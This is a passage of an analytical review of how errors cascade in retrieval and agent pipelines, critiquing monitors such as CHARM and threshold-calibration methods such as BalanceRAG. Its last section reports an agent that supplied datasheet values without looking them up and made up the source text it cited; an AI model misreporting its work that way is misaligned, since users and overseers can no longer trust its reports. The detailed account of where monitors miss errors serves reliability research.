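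To estimate P(failure, given an early error), a team needs a random sample of all its runs, including successful ones. Coders should mark the early errors without knowing how each run ended, and the team can then count how many of the marked runs failed. The same sample gives the rate of early errors. If 4% of runs contain one, as in the illustrative pipeline at the start, the team needs to sample about 2,500 runs to find 100 such runs.

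Sampling failures and successes separately takes less reading, but the team must weight the results. Suppose a pipeline has 500 failures and 9,500 successes, and coders read 95 of each. They find early errors in 90 of the failures and 10 of the successes. Scaled up to all the runs, about 474 failures and 1,000 successes had an early error, so the risk that a run with an early error fails is 474/1,474, or 32%. Without the weights, the estimate would be 90/100, or 90%.

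The estimate is sensitive to how accurately the successful runs are coded. Two of the four main judges in Shen and colleagues' study flagged a mistake in eight of ten successful runs. A coder that strict would record many spurious errors in successful runs and make the risk look too low.

Even a correct estimate of this probability doesn't show how much harm the error caused, because difficult tasks produce both more errors and more failures. *The Cost of Failure* (2026) reports that Claude Sonnet 4 succeeded in 40.2% of runs with a visible execution error and 62.5% of runs without one, but notes that task difficulty can affect this gap.

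Measuring the marginal effect of a natural error requires paired restarts. The team reruns the pipeline from the point where the error arose, many times with the wrong value and many times with the right one. The comparison is the same as in paired tests with planted errors, except that the system made the error itself.

Restarts work only if the team can recreate the exact state of the run. Shen and colleagues did this for 70 of the 94 runs they tried and dropped the rest because some outputs changed on replay. If errors in the dropped runs are more harmful or less harmful than average, leaving them out biases the estimate again.

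## A single cascade score for a retrieval pipeline

Researchers can restart a run hundreds of times in a study, but a run-time monitor must base any alarm on a single, unfinished run while a user waits for an answer. *Cascading Hallucination in Agentic RAG* (Mishra, 2026) proposes such a monitor, called CHARM, for retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a model looks up documents and answers from them. After each stage, CHARM combines three signals into one score and halts the run if the score reaches 0.55.

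The test pipeline uses GPT-4o and has five stages: forming a query, retrieving documents, reasoning about them, using tools and writing the answer. CHARM targets what Mishra calls a cascading hallucination, an early error that later stages build on without reducing it, so that each output fits the previous one but is false. A check that compares each stage only with the one before will miss such an error, as the review did in the revenue example. CHARM therefore also compares each output with the retrieved documents and with other stages.

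### Support, drift and confidence

| Signal | What CHARM measures | Cutoff | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence support (a) | How strongly the retrieved documents imply the stage's output | Support below 0.72 | 0.4 |
| Drift in meaning (b) | Distance between the embeddings of different stages' outputs | Drift above 0.18 | 0.4 |
| Rising confidence (c) | The model's confidence compared with an expected level | More than 0.15 above the expected level | 0.2 |

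CHARM measures evidence support with a small model that judges whether one text implies another. This model would probably not flag the $426 million, because the press release gives that figure. CHARM also compares later outputs with a summary of the top three documents, but this helps only if the other documents contain the right figure and the summary includes it.

The drift signal would probably miss the wrong figure too. In the drift guard that Frias audited, the 56 harmful edits moved the embedding by at most 0.168. All 56 would also pass CHARM's cutoff of 0.18 if its embedding model gives similar distances. Changed quantities were among the hardest edits to detect because they usually moved the embedding less than a faithful rewording did. Lowering the cutoff would flag many correct rewordings before it caught changed quantities.

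Rising confidence may be worth watching for. In *Evaluating RAG Reliability under Clean, Misleading, and Mixed Retrieval*, Yigit-Sert (2026) gave GPT-4o passages to read for 74 questions it had answered correctly from memory. It got 38% of them wrong with ordinary Wikipedia passages and 57% wrong with misleading ones. The wrong answers based on misleading passages also sounded more assertive than those based on ordinary passages, by 1.6 points on a scale from 0 to 2. Yigit-Sert assigned these ratings by hand, and only 28 wrong answers were based on ordinary passages.

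CHARM doesn't measure assertive wording, though. It averages the probabilities that GPT-4o gave to the words in a stage's last sentence, and a model can be nearly certain that the next word should be "possibly". After a scaling step, CHARM compares this average with an expected level:

expected confidence = (2 + sum of confidences at earlier stages) / (4 + number of earlier stages)

The expected level starts at 0.5. If the model's confidence is 0.9 at all five stages, the expected levels are 0.50, 0.58, 0.63, 0.67 and 0.70. The confidence exceeds the expected level by at least 0.20 each time, so the signal flags every stage even though the confidence never rises. The same happens at any steady confidence above 0.8. Correct answers often have high word probabilities, so this signal's false-alarm rate of only 3.9% when used alone is surprising.

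### From a product of probabilities to a weighted sum

Mishra begins with a graph of the pipeline. Each link between stages is labeled with the probability that an error at one stage is followed by an error at the next. The monitor should raise an alarm when the product of the probabilities along a path exceeds a threshold. For example, probabilities of 0.9, 0.8, 0.9 and 0.9 give a product of 0.58, which exceeds the threshold of 0.55.

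The product of the link probabilities has two problems even before CHARM replaces it. Mishra rejects a Markov model because documents retrieved early can influence every later stage, but multiplying the probabilities also relies on the Markov assumption. Mishra also estimates the probabilities in advance and keeps them fixed, so every run that follows the same path would get the same product. The product alone therefore can't show which of those runs contain an error.

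According to Mishra, computing exact path probabilities during a run is impractical, so CHARM uses this score instead:

score = 0.4a + 0.4b + 0.2c

Mishra describes the sum as an approximation of the product, but the sum includes none of the link probabilities. If one handoff almost never passes errors on, the product falls almost to zero while the sum is unaffected.

The score lies between 0 and 1 because each signal does and the weights add up to 1, but that doesn't make it a probability. A score of 0.56 would be a probability of 56% only if about 56 of every 100 runs with that score contained a cascade. *AB-RAG* (2026) also takes a weighted sum of three signals and limits it to the range from 0 to 1 so that it "can be read as a confidence". A team would have to check either score against real outcomes before treating it as a probability. It would also have to repeat the check whenever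 cascades became more or less common, because the formula doesn't account for how common they are.

*ProbGuard* (Wang, Poskitt and colleagues, 2025) describes a monitor that estimates the probability that the current run will stay safe and intervenes when it falls too low. The monitor bases this estimate on how often the system moved from one state to another in recorded runs. In one household example, the agent turned on the stove in 31 of 184 moves from a particular state, or 16.8%. The monitor needs unsafe states that a program can recognise, such as a lit stove in an empty kitchen. The method is hard to apply to factual errors, such as a wrong revenue figure, because they have no such visible sign.

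### What the weights allow

At their maximum of 1, the evidence and drift signals each add 0.4 to the score and the confidence signal adds 0.2, so no single signal can reach the alarm threshold of 0.55. An output that the documents flatly contradict therefore raises no alarm if its embedding has barely moved and the model's confidence looks normal.

Very different runs can also get the same score.

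| | Evidence (a) | Drift (b) | Confidence (c) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run 1 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0 | 0.28 + 0.28 + 0 = 0.56 |
| Run 2 | 1.0 | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.40 + 0.04 + 0.12 = 0.56 |

In run 1, the output has moderately weak support and its meaning has shifted, while in run 2 the output has no support but its meaning has hardly changed. Both runs score 0.56, so an operator who sees only the score can't tell whether to look for a bad source or for a stage that took the output off topic.

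CHARM uses the separate signals to choose a repair, but it would treat these two runs alike. If the alarm came at the third stage, its rules would send both to a gate that lets an output through when the model's confidence is high enough. That is a poor remedy for run 1, where the confidence signal showed nothing unusual, because the gate could let a confident wrong output through.

Mishra doesn't explain how CHARM converts the cutoffs of 0.72, 0.18 and 0.15 into scores between 0 and 1. The scores must be graded, because Mishra says that equal weights raised the false-alarm rate, which couldn't happen if each signal were either 0 or 1. An alarm would then require any two of the three signals, the exact weights would hardly matter, and thresholds of 0.45, 0.50, 0.55 and 0.60 would all give the same alarms.

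If the scores are instead the measured deviations, an output at all three cutoffs has a = 0.28, b = 0.18 and c = 0.15. Its combined score is 0.21, so a run could exceed all three cutoffs without triggering an alarm. The actual conversion must lie between these extremes or follow another rule, and reproducing CHARM requires knowing it.

The same gap makes the tests of individual signals hard to interpret. Mishra ran them on HotpotQA, a set of questions that each require facts from two documents.

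| Version tested | Planted errors detected | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence only | 61.2% | 4.8% |
| Drift only | 54.7% | 5.1% |
| Confidence only | 38.3% | 3.9% |
| Evidence and drift | 79.4% | 5.0% |
| All three signals | 86.1% | 5.2% |
| Full CHARM | 92.5% | 5.3% |

Under the published rule, the first three versions would have detected nothing, since one signal alone can't reach 0.55. They must have used another rule, perhaps an alarm whenever the signal crossed its own cutoff. The two-signal version is also puzzling. If it required both signals to fire, it couldn't detect more than 54.7%. If either was enough, a false-alarm rate of 5.0% would mean that the two signals raised almost exactly the same false alarms.

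Full CHARM's detection rate was 6.4 points higher than that of the version with all three signals. That version lacks only the component that adds up the signals and compares the total with the threshold, so it is unclear how it raised alarms. Full CHARM also took 37 milliseconds longer per stage, far more than adding three numbers requires. Mishra credits the confidence signal with a gain of 6.4 points, but in the table that signal adds 6.7 points, and the 6.4-point gain comes from adding the last component, which is unexplained. We therefore can't tell from the table how much each signal contributes to the score of 0.4a + 0.4b + 0.2c.

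### Results on planted errors

The main test used 1,500 runs with planted errors. Mishra replaced the top document with a false one in 500 runs and added a misleading hint to the reasoning in 400. In another 400, the document collection contained material designed to mislead the system. The last 200 mixed these methods with a fourth, which removed hedging words such as "possibly".

| Monitor | What it examines | Planted errors detected | False alarms |
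|---|---|---|---|
| CHARM | Every stage | 89.4% | 5.3% |
| RAGAS | Retrieved documents | 41.7% | 4.1% |
| SelfCheckGPT | Final answer | 24.3% | 6.2% |
| GPT-4o reviewing itself | Final answer | 12.8% | 14.5% |

CHARM gets credit for a detection only if the alarm comes no later than one stage after the planted error. A monitor that reads only the final answer, such as SelfCheckGPT, can't catch a retrieval error that early. Yet SelfCheckGPT has a detection rate of 26.1% on HotpotQA, where the planted errors were false documents. Mishra must have scored it by a more lenient rule, and CHARM's rate would also be higher under some lenient rule.

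CHARM also reduced the number of wrong final answers by 82.1%, compared with 18.5% for SelfCheckGPT. But CHARM included repairs, such as searching again or returning to an earlier stage, and Mishra lists no repairs for SelfCheckGPT. The comparison therefore doesn't separate the effect of detecting errors from the effect of fixing them. Singh and Pawar's comparison of gates with an end check has the same problem.

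### How often an alarm is right

The probability that an alarm is right depends on the detection rate, the false-alarm rate and the base rate, which here is the share of all runs that contain a cascade.

Suppose 2% of 100,000 runs contain a cascade. CHARM detects 89.4% of those 2,000 runs, which gives 1,788 true alarms and 212 missed cascades. It also raises an alarm on 5.3% of the other 98,000 runs, which gives about 5,194 false alarms. The share of alarms that are right is

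1,788 / (1,788 + 5,194) ≈ 25.6%

or about one in four. An alarm raises the chance of a cascade from 2% to about 26%, and the absence of one lowers it to 0.23%. The alarm is still useful, but an operator who treated each one as a confirmed error would be wrong three times out of four.

| Runs with a cascade | True alarms per 100,000 runs | False alarms per 100,000 runs | Alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
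| 0.5% | 447 | 5,274 | 7.8% |
| 2% | 1,788 | 5,194 | 25.6% |
| 5% | 4,470 | 5,035 | 47.0% |
| 10% | 8,940 | 4,770 | 65.2% |

In the test, planted errors were far more common than cascades are likely to be in practice. With 1,500 altered runs and 600 clean ones, about 98% of the alarms were right. At least 5.6% of runs must contain a cascade for half of the alarms to be right. Improving the pipeline also makes its alarms less reliable, because cascades become rarer while the number of false alarms stays about the same.

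The odds form of the calculation shows which property of a monitor matters most:

odds after an alarm = odds before × (detection rate / false-alarm rate)

For CHARM, the ratio in brackets is about 17. *HALLMARK* (Kim, Brendel and Reizinger, 2026) applies the same reasoning to programs that look for made-up citations in research papers. The best independent checker caught 47.6% of the false citations and wrongly flagged 5.0% of the real ones, a ratio of 9.5. If 2% of citations were false, only about 16% of its flags would be right. Another checker caught 91.6% of the false citations but wrongly flagged 16.1% of the real ones, a ratio of 5.7, so only about 10% of its flags would be right at the same base rate.

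CHARM raises more false alarms on longer pipelines because it checks every stage. Its false-alarm rate of 5.3% applies to runs of five stages. If false alarms at different stages were independent and equally likely, the rate for a run of 20 stages would be about 20%. With the same detection rate and a base rate of 2%, only about one alarm in 12 would be correct.

### Planted errors and natural failures

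CHARM flagged all 1,500 planted errors before the final stage, but 10.6% count as missed because it flagged them after the one-stage deadline. If any alarm before the final stage counts, the example above has 2,000 true alarms and no missed cascades, and about 28% of alarms are correct.

The monitor's perfect record on 1,500 errors partly reflects how Mishra made them. Mishra reviewed each of the 200 mixed runs to confirm that the planted error produced a detectable cascade. Mishra also acknowledges that the planted errors were designed to differ in meaning from correct text, which suits a monitor that measures meaning.

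In a small pilot, Mishra ran CHARM on 50 HotpotQA runs that had ended in a wrong answer without any planted error. CHARM flagged 38 of them (76%, 95% confidence interval about 63% to 86%) and missed the other 12.

Whether this counts against CHARM depends on what it should catch. Mishra found that the 12 errors it missed arose only when the system wrote its final answer, so they were not cascades. Of the 38 flagged runs, 34 looked like cascades and four contained unrelated errors. On this reading, CHARM flagged all 34 natural cascades, and the 24% of runs it missed fall outside cascade risk, although a confident wrong answer harms the user equally wherever the error began. But Mishra classified the runs knowing which ones CHARM had flagged, and someone who sorted all 50 without knowing this might find early errors among the 12.

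*The Semantic Illusion* (Sinha, 2025) gives a stronger reason to doubt results on planted errors. Sinha combined embedding distance, evidence support and a word-level comparison into one score, then set the threshold to catch about 95% of wrong answers. When the wrong answers were made by swapping answers between questions, the false-alarm rate was 0%. On three sets of errors written by language models, it was 50%, 88% and 100%. Evidence support alone, measured much as CHARM measures it, had a false-alarm rate of 100% on the hardest set.

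An alarm carries almost no information when the false-alarm rate is 88%. With a base rate of 2% and 95% detection, about 2.2% of alarms would be right, hardly more than if the operator picked runs at random. GPT-4o-mini, used as a judge on the hardest set, had a much lower false-alarm rate of 7% but caught only 67% of the errors. CHARM's clean runs were genuine model outputs, so its 5.3% false-alarm rate is not an artefact of planting errors. The 50 natural failures are too few to show whether CHARM could keep that rate and still catch errors as subtle as those in Sinha's sets.

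### Errors that merely occur together

Mishra estimates the link probabilities by counting how often an error at one stage is followed by an error at the next. Mishra acknowledges that this treats errors that occur together as evidence that one caused the other, although a hard question can cause both.

Suppose 200 of 1,000 questions are hard, and each stage gets them wrong 60% of the time. The other 800 are easy, and each stage gets them wrong 5% of the time. No stage affects another. The first stage makes 160 errors (120 on hard questions and 40 on easy ones), and the second stage is also wrong in 74 of those cases. Mishra's method would give a propagation probability of 74/160, or 46%, although the true effect is zero. QUIVER's occurrence-lift subtracts the second stage's 10% error rate after a correct first stage, which still leaves an apparent effect of 36 percentage points.

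*When Failures Propagate* (Pothuru, Setty and Vidra, 2026) tested propagation more directly. It changed one fact in a retrieved document and let the agent continue, with the option to search again. The agents were GPT-4o-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, answering questions from HotpotQA and MuSiQue, two of the sets that Mishra used. The final answer was still right in 71% of runs when the change came at the first search, 70% at the second and 27% at the third. The 27% figure comes from 48 runs, all on MuSiQue, whose harder questions may explain part of the drop.

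Of 177 wrong answers, 60 contained the planted value and 117 were wrong in some other way. For example, one agent read a document in which an unrelated name had replaced East Timor and then reported that it couldn't find the president's name. A count of errors at successive stages would include both kinds of wrong answer as propagated errors, although only the 60 repeat the original mistake.

Even this experiment doesn't give a marginal effect, because Pothuru and colleagues have not yet rerun the same cases without a planted fault.

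The high recovery rates could make CHARM's alarms less valuable, because Mishra counts every run with a planted error as a cascade, even though some might have ended correctly without help. In the example with a 2% base rate, CHARM would raise 1,788 true alarms and, at its reported repair rate of 91.3%, resolve 1,632 of them. If all of those runs would otherwise have failed, automatic repairs would do more good than harm unless they spoiled over 31% of the 5,194 correct runs that CHARM flags by mistake. If 70% would have recovered anyway, only about 490 repairs would make a difference, and the limit would fall to about 9%. Mishra doesn't report how often repairs spoil correct runs.

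### How the threshold was chosen

The false-alarm rate comes from a small sample of uncertain size. Mishra lists 200, 150, 150 and 100 clean runs, which add up to 600, but gives the total as 500, possibly leaving out the last 100. With either total, the 95% confidence interval is about 4% to 7.5%. At a base rate of 2%, the share of alarms that are correct could therefore be anywhere from a fifth to a third.

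Mishra set the cutoffs and the alarm threshold on a tenth of each dataset and tested CHARM on the rest, but the test runs still contained the same kinds of questions and planted errors. One stress test suggests that the rates depend on the material. When Mishra added three documents that were close to the subject but wrong, detection on the mixed set fell from 91.2% to 84.1%, and the false-alarm rate was 7.8%. With those rates and a 2% base rate, 18% of alarms would be correct. Legal or scientific documents could change the rates more, and Mishra recommends resetting the thresholds for each new field.

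The method for choosing 0.55 also ignores the base rate. Mishra tried six thresholds from 0.40 to 0.65 and kept the one with the highest harmonic mean of the detection rate and the share of clean runs that pass. That mean gives a percentage point of detection about the same weight as a percentage point of false alarms. In 100,000 runs with a 2% base rate, a point of detection is 20 runs, while a point of false alarms is 980 clean runs.

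Suppose a higher threshold detected only 80% of cascades but reduced false alarms to 1%. Its harmonic mean would be 0.885, compared with 0.920 for CHARM's published rates, so Mishra's search would reject it. But it would raise 1,600 true alarms and 980 false ones, so 62% of its alarms would be right instead of 26%. It would also miss 188 more cascades, which a team with few reviewers might accept but a hospital might not. Mishra reports results only at a threshold of 0.55, so neither the team nor the hospital can tell whether a higher one would give them this option.

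## Thresholds set to an error budget

Mishra set CHARM's alarm threshold at 0.55 because that value scored best of the six tried. A team can instead first set an error budget, the share of wrong answers it will tolerate, and then look for a threshold that stays within it. In *BalanceRAG*, Jia, Ye and colleagues (2026) do this for a question-answering system with two thresholds. They call the system a cascade, meaning that it falls back from one method to another, not that errors spread from stage to stage.

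### Answer, look up or decline

The system first answers from the model's own knowledge. If that answer looks too uncertain, it retrieves four passages and answers again. If the second answer also looks too uncertain, it declines to answer.

To measure uncertainty, the system samples 20 answers to the same question and groups them by meaning. The score is the entropy of the groups:

uncertainty = −(sum over groups of share × log₂ share)

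The score is 0 when all 20 answers agree, 0.286 when 19 agree and one differs, and 4.22 when the 20 answers have 19 different meanings. The published scores fit base-2 logarithms. In one example, the thresholds were 0.286 for the direct answer and 0.748 for the answer with passages, so the system accepted a direct answer only if at least 19 samples agreed, but accepted a 16–4 split when the model had passages. When asked who sailed to the land where the bong tree grows, the model without passages named the poet Alfred Noyes, with a score of 4.22. With passages, it correctly named the Owl and the Pussycat, with a score of 0.286, and the system accepted that answer.

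### Testing one fixed threshold

Suppose a team fixes a single threshold in advance and tries it on held-out questions. The system accepts 500 answers, and 15 of them are wrong. The observed error rate is 3%, but the true rate could be higher. Its one-sided 95% upper bound is about 4.6%, so the threshold meets a 5% budget but not a 4% one.

The same test can be written as a p-value. If the true error rate were exactly 5%, 15 or fewer errors would turn up only 2.0% of the time, which is rare enough to reject that possibility. If it were 4%, they would turn up 15% of the time. Jia and colleagues calculate this for every pair of thresholds:

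p = P(Bin(M, α) ≤ K)

Here M is the number of accepted answers, K the number of those that are wrong, and α the error budget. Bin(M, α) is the random number of errors among M answers if each is independently wrong with probability α.

### Why many thresholds need a correction

A test at the 5% significance level wrongly passes a threshold that is just over budget about once in 20 tries. If a team tests 20 such thresholds on independent data, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. The chance is lower if the thresholds are tested on the same questions, because the results are correlated, but a team that picks the loosest threshold that passed is still likely to pick one that passed by chance.

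The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% by the number of thresholds tested. The result above has a p-value of 2.0%, so it would still pass if the team had tested two thresholds (2.5% each) but not three (1.7% each). *Learn then Test* (2021) sets out the general approach. The team can choose any setting that passes, as long as the correction limits the chance of passing even one unsafe setting.

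With two thresholds, there can be hundreds of pairs to test, and Bonferroni becomes very strict. On a grid of 20 by 20 with a total allowance of 10%, each pair would have to pass at 0.025%. BalanceRAG uses the order of the pairs to avoid this:

1. It sets aside 40% of the held-out questions to find a promising starting pair, and runs the tests on the other 60%.
2. The starting pair gets the whole 10% allowance. If its p-value is below that, the pair is certified.
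3. A certified pair hands its allowance to its neighbours, each of which loosens one of the two thresholds by one step.
4. The tests continue until no remaining pair passes.
5. Among the certified pairs, the system uses the one that accepted the most questions.

By default, pairs one step from the start get an error allowance of 5% each and pairs two steps away get 3.3% each, provided everything before them passed. Because an allowance moves to later pairs only after a success, the total chance of certifying any unsafe pair stays at or below 10%.

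Jia and colleagues compared three ways of choosing the pair on 500 random splits of the same data, with a 10% error budget and the model Llama 3.1 8B.

| Method | Average error | Questions answered | Splits within budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loosest pair with observed error under 10% | 10.2% | 81.2% | 40.2% |
| Bonferroni | 7.8% | 51.9% | 100% |
| BalanceRAG | 8.9% | 71.8% | 94.2% |

The first method exceeded the error budget in about 60% of splits. Repeated testing accounts for only part of that, since the method also leaves no margin for chance. Even a single threshold with an observed error just under 10% would often turn out to have an error above 10%.

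### What the guarantee covers

The guarantee is

P(R ≤ α) ≥ 1 − δ, where R = P(answer is wrong, given that the system accepts it)

The guarantee requires that the held-out questions and future questions are independent draws from the same distribution. It says that the thresholds' true error rate is within the budget α with probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of the held-out questions. If α and δ are both 10%, at least nine in ten calibrations would produce thresholds with a true error rate of 10% or less. An unlucky draw can still produce thresholds that exceed the budget, and a particular batch of answers can exceed it even when the thresholds' true error rate does not.

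The error rate is conditional on acceptance, so it leaves out the questions the system declined. In the table above, BalanceRAG answered 71.8% of questions and got 8.9% of those wrong, so about 6.4% of all questions got a wrong answer. The guarantee also doesn't ensure that the system is useful, because one that declines 99% of questions can still meet any budget.

### Results on three question sets

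The main tests used eight small open models from the Qwen, Llama and Vicuna families and three public sets of factual questions. Error budgets ran from 10% to 18% on TriviaQA and SQuAD v2 and from 15% to 23% on Natural Questions. The results below for the two Llama models are averages over 100 random splits of the data into equal calibration and test halves.

| Model and questions | Budget | Achieved error | Questions answered | Right answers, joint thresholds | Right answers, separate thresholds | Right answers, always looking up |
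|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B, TriviaQA | 12% | 10.9% | 63.8% | 1,774 | 1,488 | 1,532 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, TriviaQA | 12% | 10.8% | 85.7% | 2,430 | 2,084 | 2,198 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, SQuAD v2 | 12% | 10.7% | 79.5% | 1,591 | – | 1,617 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, SQuAD v2 | 12% | 11.2% | 97.3% | 1,819 | – | 1,831 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, Natural Questions | 17% | 14.0% | 68.5% | 531 | – | 562 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, Natural Questions | 17% | 15.1% | 99.0% | 753 | 736 | 760 |

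Separate tuning picks a threshold for direct answers, then one for the remaining questions. Each stage must meet the error budget by itself, with half the allowed chance of a wrong certification. Joint tuning only requires the combined error to meet the budget. If 4% of 600 direct answers and 16% of 400 looked-up answers are wrong, the combined error is 8.8%, which meets a 10% budget even though the second stage alone would not. On TriviaQA with a 12% budget, joint tuning kept 17 to 19% more correct answers than separate tuning.

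The dashes mean that separate tuning found no usable thresholds. This is hard to reconcile with the published procedure, which sends every question to the lookup stage if no threshold for direct answers passes. It should therefore do almost as well as looking up every answer. Jia and colleagues may have counted a failure at the first stage as a failure of the whole method, so the TriviaQA rows are the fairer comparison.

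Always looking up kept slightly more right answers on the other two sets, where retrieval helped most. With Qwen3-4B on TriviaQA and a 10% error budget, BalanceRAG found no safe pair, while always looking up kept 2,505 right answers. Any advantage BalanceRAG has on these two sets would have to come from using less computation, since it answers some questions without a lookup. But the published figures for that reduction don't count the 20 sampled answers that each uncertainty score requires.

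A better uncertainty score lets the system answer more questions within the same error budget. On TriviaQA with Qwen2.5-7B and a 10% budget, the system answered 84% of questions when it used the entropy of grouped answers and 70% when it used the probabilities of the words in a single answer. *Stability-Compensated Threshold Calibration for Selection-Conditioned Risk Control in Large Language Models* (2026) distinguishes a score's ability to pick out right answers from the risk of a threshold chosen on limited data.

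### Thresholds in deployed systems

Operators' documentation describes simpler methods. Rossum, which sells software that extracts data from business documents, sends fields to human review when their confidence falls below a threshold. The default threshold is 0.8 in its technical reference and 0.975 in an older help page, now marked as deprecated. Neither page reports a measured error rate for its default.

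The two pages also interpret the threshold differently. The reference warns that the threshold is not the accuracy of the fields that pass. If the scores are well calibrated, fields above 0.8 should be right more than 80% of the time, because many score well above the minimum. The help page treats 0.975 as a maximum error rate of 2.5% for documents exported automatically. That could hold for single fields, but if documents have ten fields, each with an independent 97.5% chance of being right, about 22% of documents will contain an error. The help page advises customers to test on their own data.

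The US Bureau of Labor Statistics tuned its threshold on measured accuracy. Its model assigns standard codes to reports of workplace injuries when its confidence exceeds a set value, which the bureau doesn't give (*Automated Coding of Injury and Illness Data*). *Autocoding the Survey of Occupational Injuries and Illnesses*, by the bureau's economist Alexander Measure, describes how the bureau looked for the threshold with the best overall quality. For each threshold between 0 and 100%, it used the model's code above the threshold and the human code below it, then compared the results with 1,000 cases coded by experts. Unlike a rule based only on the model's errors, this method accounts for human mistakes, but it sets no upper limit on the error rate.

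Wikimedia's Automoderator automatically reverts suspect edits to wikis. Its specification on Wikimedia Phabricator, a site for planning software work, sets a cautious default threshold of 1 and treats any setting below 0.95 as 0.95, so that communities don't accidentally revert many good edits. The specification doesn't include an error rate for either value.

### When the conditions change

A certified threshold can stop working when the inputs change. Saeed, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *SHIFT-JEV*, certified thresholds for models that choose among fixed options, then tested them on new subjects, different mixes of right answers and altered lists of options. The error rate exceeded a 10% budget in 3 to 5 of 27 tests with their best uncertainty score, and in 5 to 15 with a simpler score, the probability of the model's top choice. They acknowledge that no guarantee is possible for changes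 that the calibration data don't cover.

The Bureau of Labor Statistics faced such a change in 2020. It sent every case that mentioned "covid" or "corona" to human coders because the model's training data contained no such cases. The share of occupation codes assigned automatically fell from 90% to 65%, according to its *Percent of SOII codes automatically assigned by survey year*. The bureau could write that rule because it knew what was new, but an unfamiliar kind of press release that leads to wrong figures might not contain such an obvious keyword. Measure also recommends holding back a sample of cases for continual reassessment, which can reveal changes nobody anticipated.

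Dependent cases can invalidate the guarantee even when nothing changes. Suppose the 500 accepted answers in the earlier example came from 100 documents, five from each, and misreading a document makes all five of its answers wrong. The 15 errors then come from three misread documents out of 100. This raises the upper bound from 4.6% to about 7.6%, so the threshold no longer meets the 5% budget.

The guarantee also depends on how the team decides which answers are wrong. Jia and colleagues normally counted an answer as right if it was similar enough to the reference answer. By that rule, Llama 3.1 8B got 14.8% of TriviaQA questions wrong with lookups and 20.2% wrong without. When another language model judged the same answers, the error rates were 26.9% with lookups and 12.8% without, so lookups lowered the error rate under the first rule but raised it under the second. Human labels can be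 uncertain too. *Deep neural networks for worker injury autocoding* (Measure, 2017) reports that when the Bureau of Labor Statistics had experts code 1,000 injury cases, pairs of experts agreed only 70.4% of the time.

### Rare early faults within a low average

Even when all its conditions hold, the guarantee limits only the average error among accepted answers. If g is the share of accepted answers with an early fault, r is their error rate and s is the error rate of the rest, then

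average error = g × r + (1 − g) × s

An average error of at most α therefore only ensures that r is at most α/g. With a 5% budget, if 20% of accepted answers contain an early fault, up to a quarter of those could be wrong. If only 1% do, the budget sets no limit on r. Suppose a system accepts 10,000 answers, 100 of them with an early fault. If 60 of those 100 are wrong, along with 2% of the other 9,900, r is 60% but the average error is 2.6%, well within the budget.

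Salem, Pontes and colleagues (2026), in *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models*, tested thresholds on multiple-choice questions grouped by subject and difficulty. When the mix of groups shifted, a single threshold failed to keep errors within the limit for every group in up to 47% of trials. With separate thresholds for the groups, two models never exceeded the limit in 500 trials on one set of science questions, but the share of questions answered fell by 22 to 37 percentage points. On a harder set, the models either declined every question or still exceeded the limit in some group.

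Early faults are harder to handle this way. By the rule of three, certifying a 5% error rate for them requires about 60 accepted answers from runs with an early fault, all of them correct. Planting errors can supply these cases, but to apply a separate threshold, the system must also recognise which runs contain a fault. Salem and colleagues could sort questions by subject in advance, whereas a pipeline that could detect early faults could correct them and would have little need for a threshold.

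The uncertainty score may not help either. If a shared failure produces the same wrong figure in all 20 sampled answers, the uncertainty is zero and the answer passes even the strictest threshold. The design agents' silent failures, which had a mean confidence of 0.93, would also pass many thresholds.

BalanceRAG could expose this weakness because it can enforce two limits at once, certifying a pair of thresholds only if it passes both tests. Jia and colleagues used the second limit to cap how often the system looks things up. With Llama 3.1 8B and a 15% error budget, a 20% cap cut the share of questions answered after a lookup from 40% to 17%, and the share answered overall from 99.6% to 94.5%. A team could instead apply the second limit to accepted answers from runs with planted early errors. If no pair of thresholds on the current score passed both tests, the team would know that it needs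 a better score or an independent check.

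## What single scores hide about a whole system

Suppose that in two pipelines, every early error leads to a confident wrong answer unless a checker flags it. Pipeline A makes an early error in 10% of runs, and its checker flags nine out of ten of them. Pipeline B makes an early error in 1% of runs, but its checker flags none. Both pipelines therefore have a silent-failure rate of 1%.

| | Pipeline A | Pipeline B |
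|---|---|---|
| Runs with an early error | 10% | 1% |
| Catch rate | 90% | 0% |
| Silent failures | 1% | 1% |
| Silent failures if the checker stops working | 10% | 1% |
| Silent failures with a 95% catch rate | 0.5% | 0.05% |

The 1% score doesn't show that A depends heavily on its checker, or that B would gain more from a better one. Other scores can move in the wrong direction. If a dashboard counts flagged errors, A's count drops from 9% of runs to zero when the checker breaks, so the pipeline appears to improve while its silent failures increase tenfold.

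In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) argue that no single metric can show how an agent behaves, and they propose twelve that cover consistency, robustness, predictability and safety. Across 15 models, they found that recent gains in capability had brought only small improvements in reliability, so a rising accuracy score can be a poor guide to these four properties.

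### Right values from an agent that never opened the document

*Fidelity Is Not Enough*, an August 2026 study by Qing Ye and Meng-Hsuan Lin of the chipmaker Infineon, began with a misleading score. Their agents look up values in the datasheets of electronic components, such as the operating range of a pressure sensor. The usual score, called fidelity, measures whether the extracted value matches the datasheet. One model got every value right without making any tool calls. A formatting setting had forced it to begin with the finished answer, so it couldn't call a tool. It gave values it had never looked up and made up the source text. Ye and Lin later found that their prompts had leaked the answers during part of development, which may explain why the values were right.

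They then built a second instrument that reads the log of tool calls and ignores the extracted value. It applies two rules to answers that have passed the fidelity test:

- **Tool bypass:** the agent never looked inside the datasheet.
- **Verification skipped:** the agent looked inside but never used the text search or the table extractor, the tools it would need for a second look.

To test both instruments, Ye and Lin ran Claude Sonnet 4.6 twice on each of 25 values, once without the datasheet navigation tools and once without the cross-checking tools. In each run, they fixed the answer to one that had already passed the fidelity test. The fidelity score flagged none of the 50 runs, and the log rules flagged all 50.

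The test's design guaranteed the log rules' perfect result, as noted earlier, and also the fidelity score's zero, because the test used only answers that had passed that score. The test shows only that a defective process can produce a right value. The 50 runs matter because an agent that doesn't read the document may get the next value wrong, but they aren't silent failures in the sense used here, since their final values were right.

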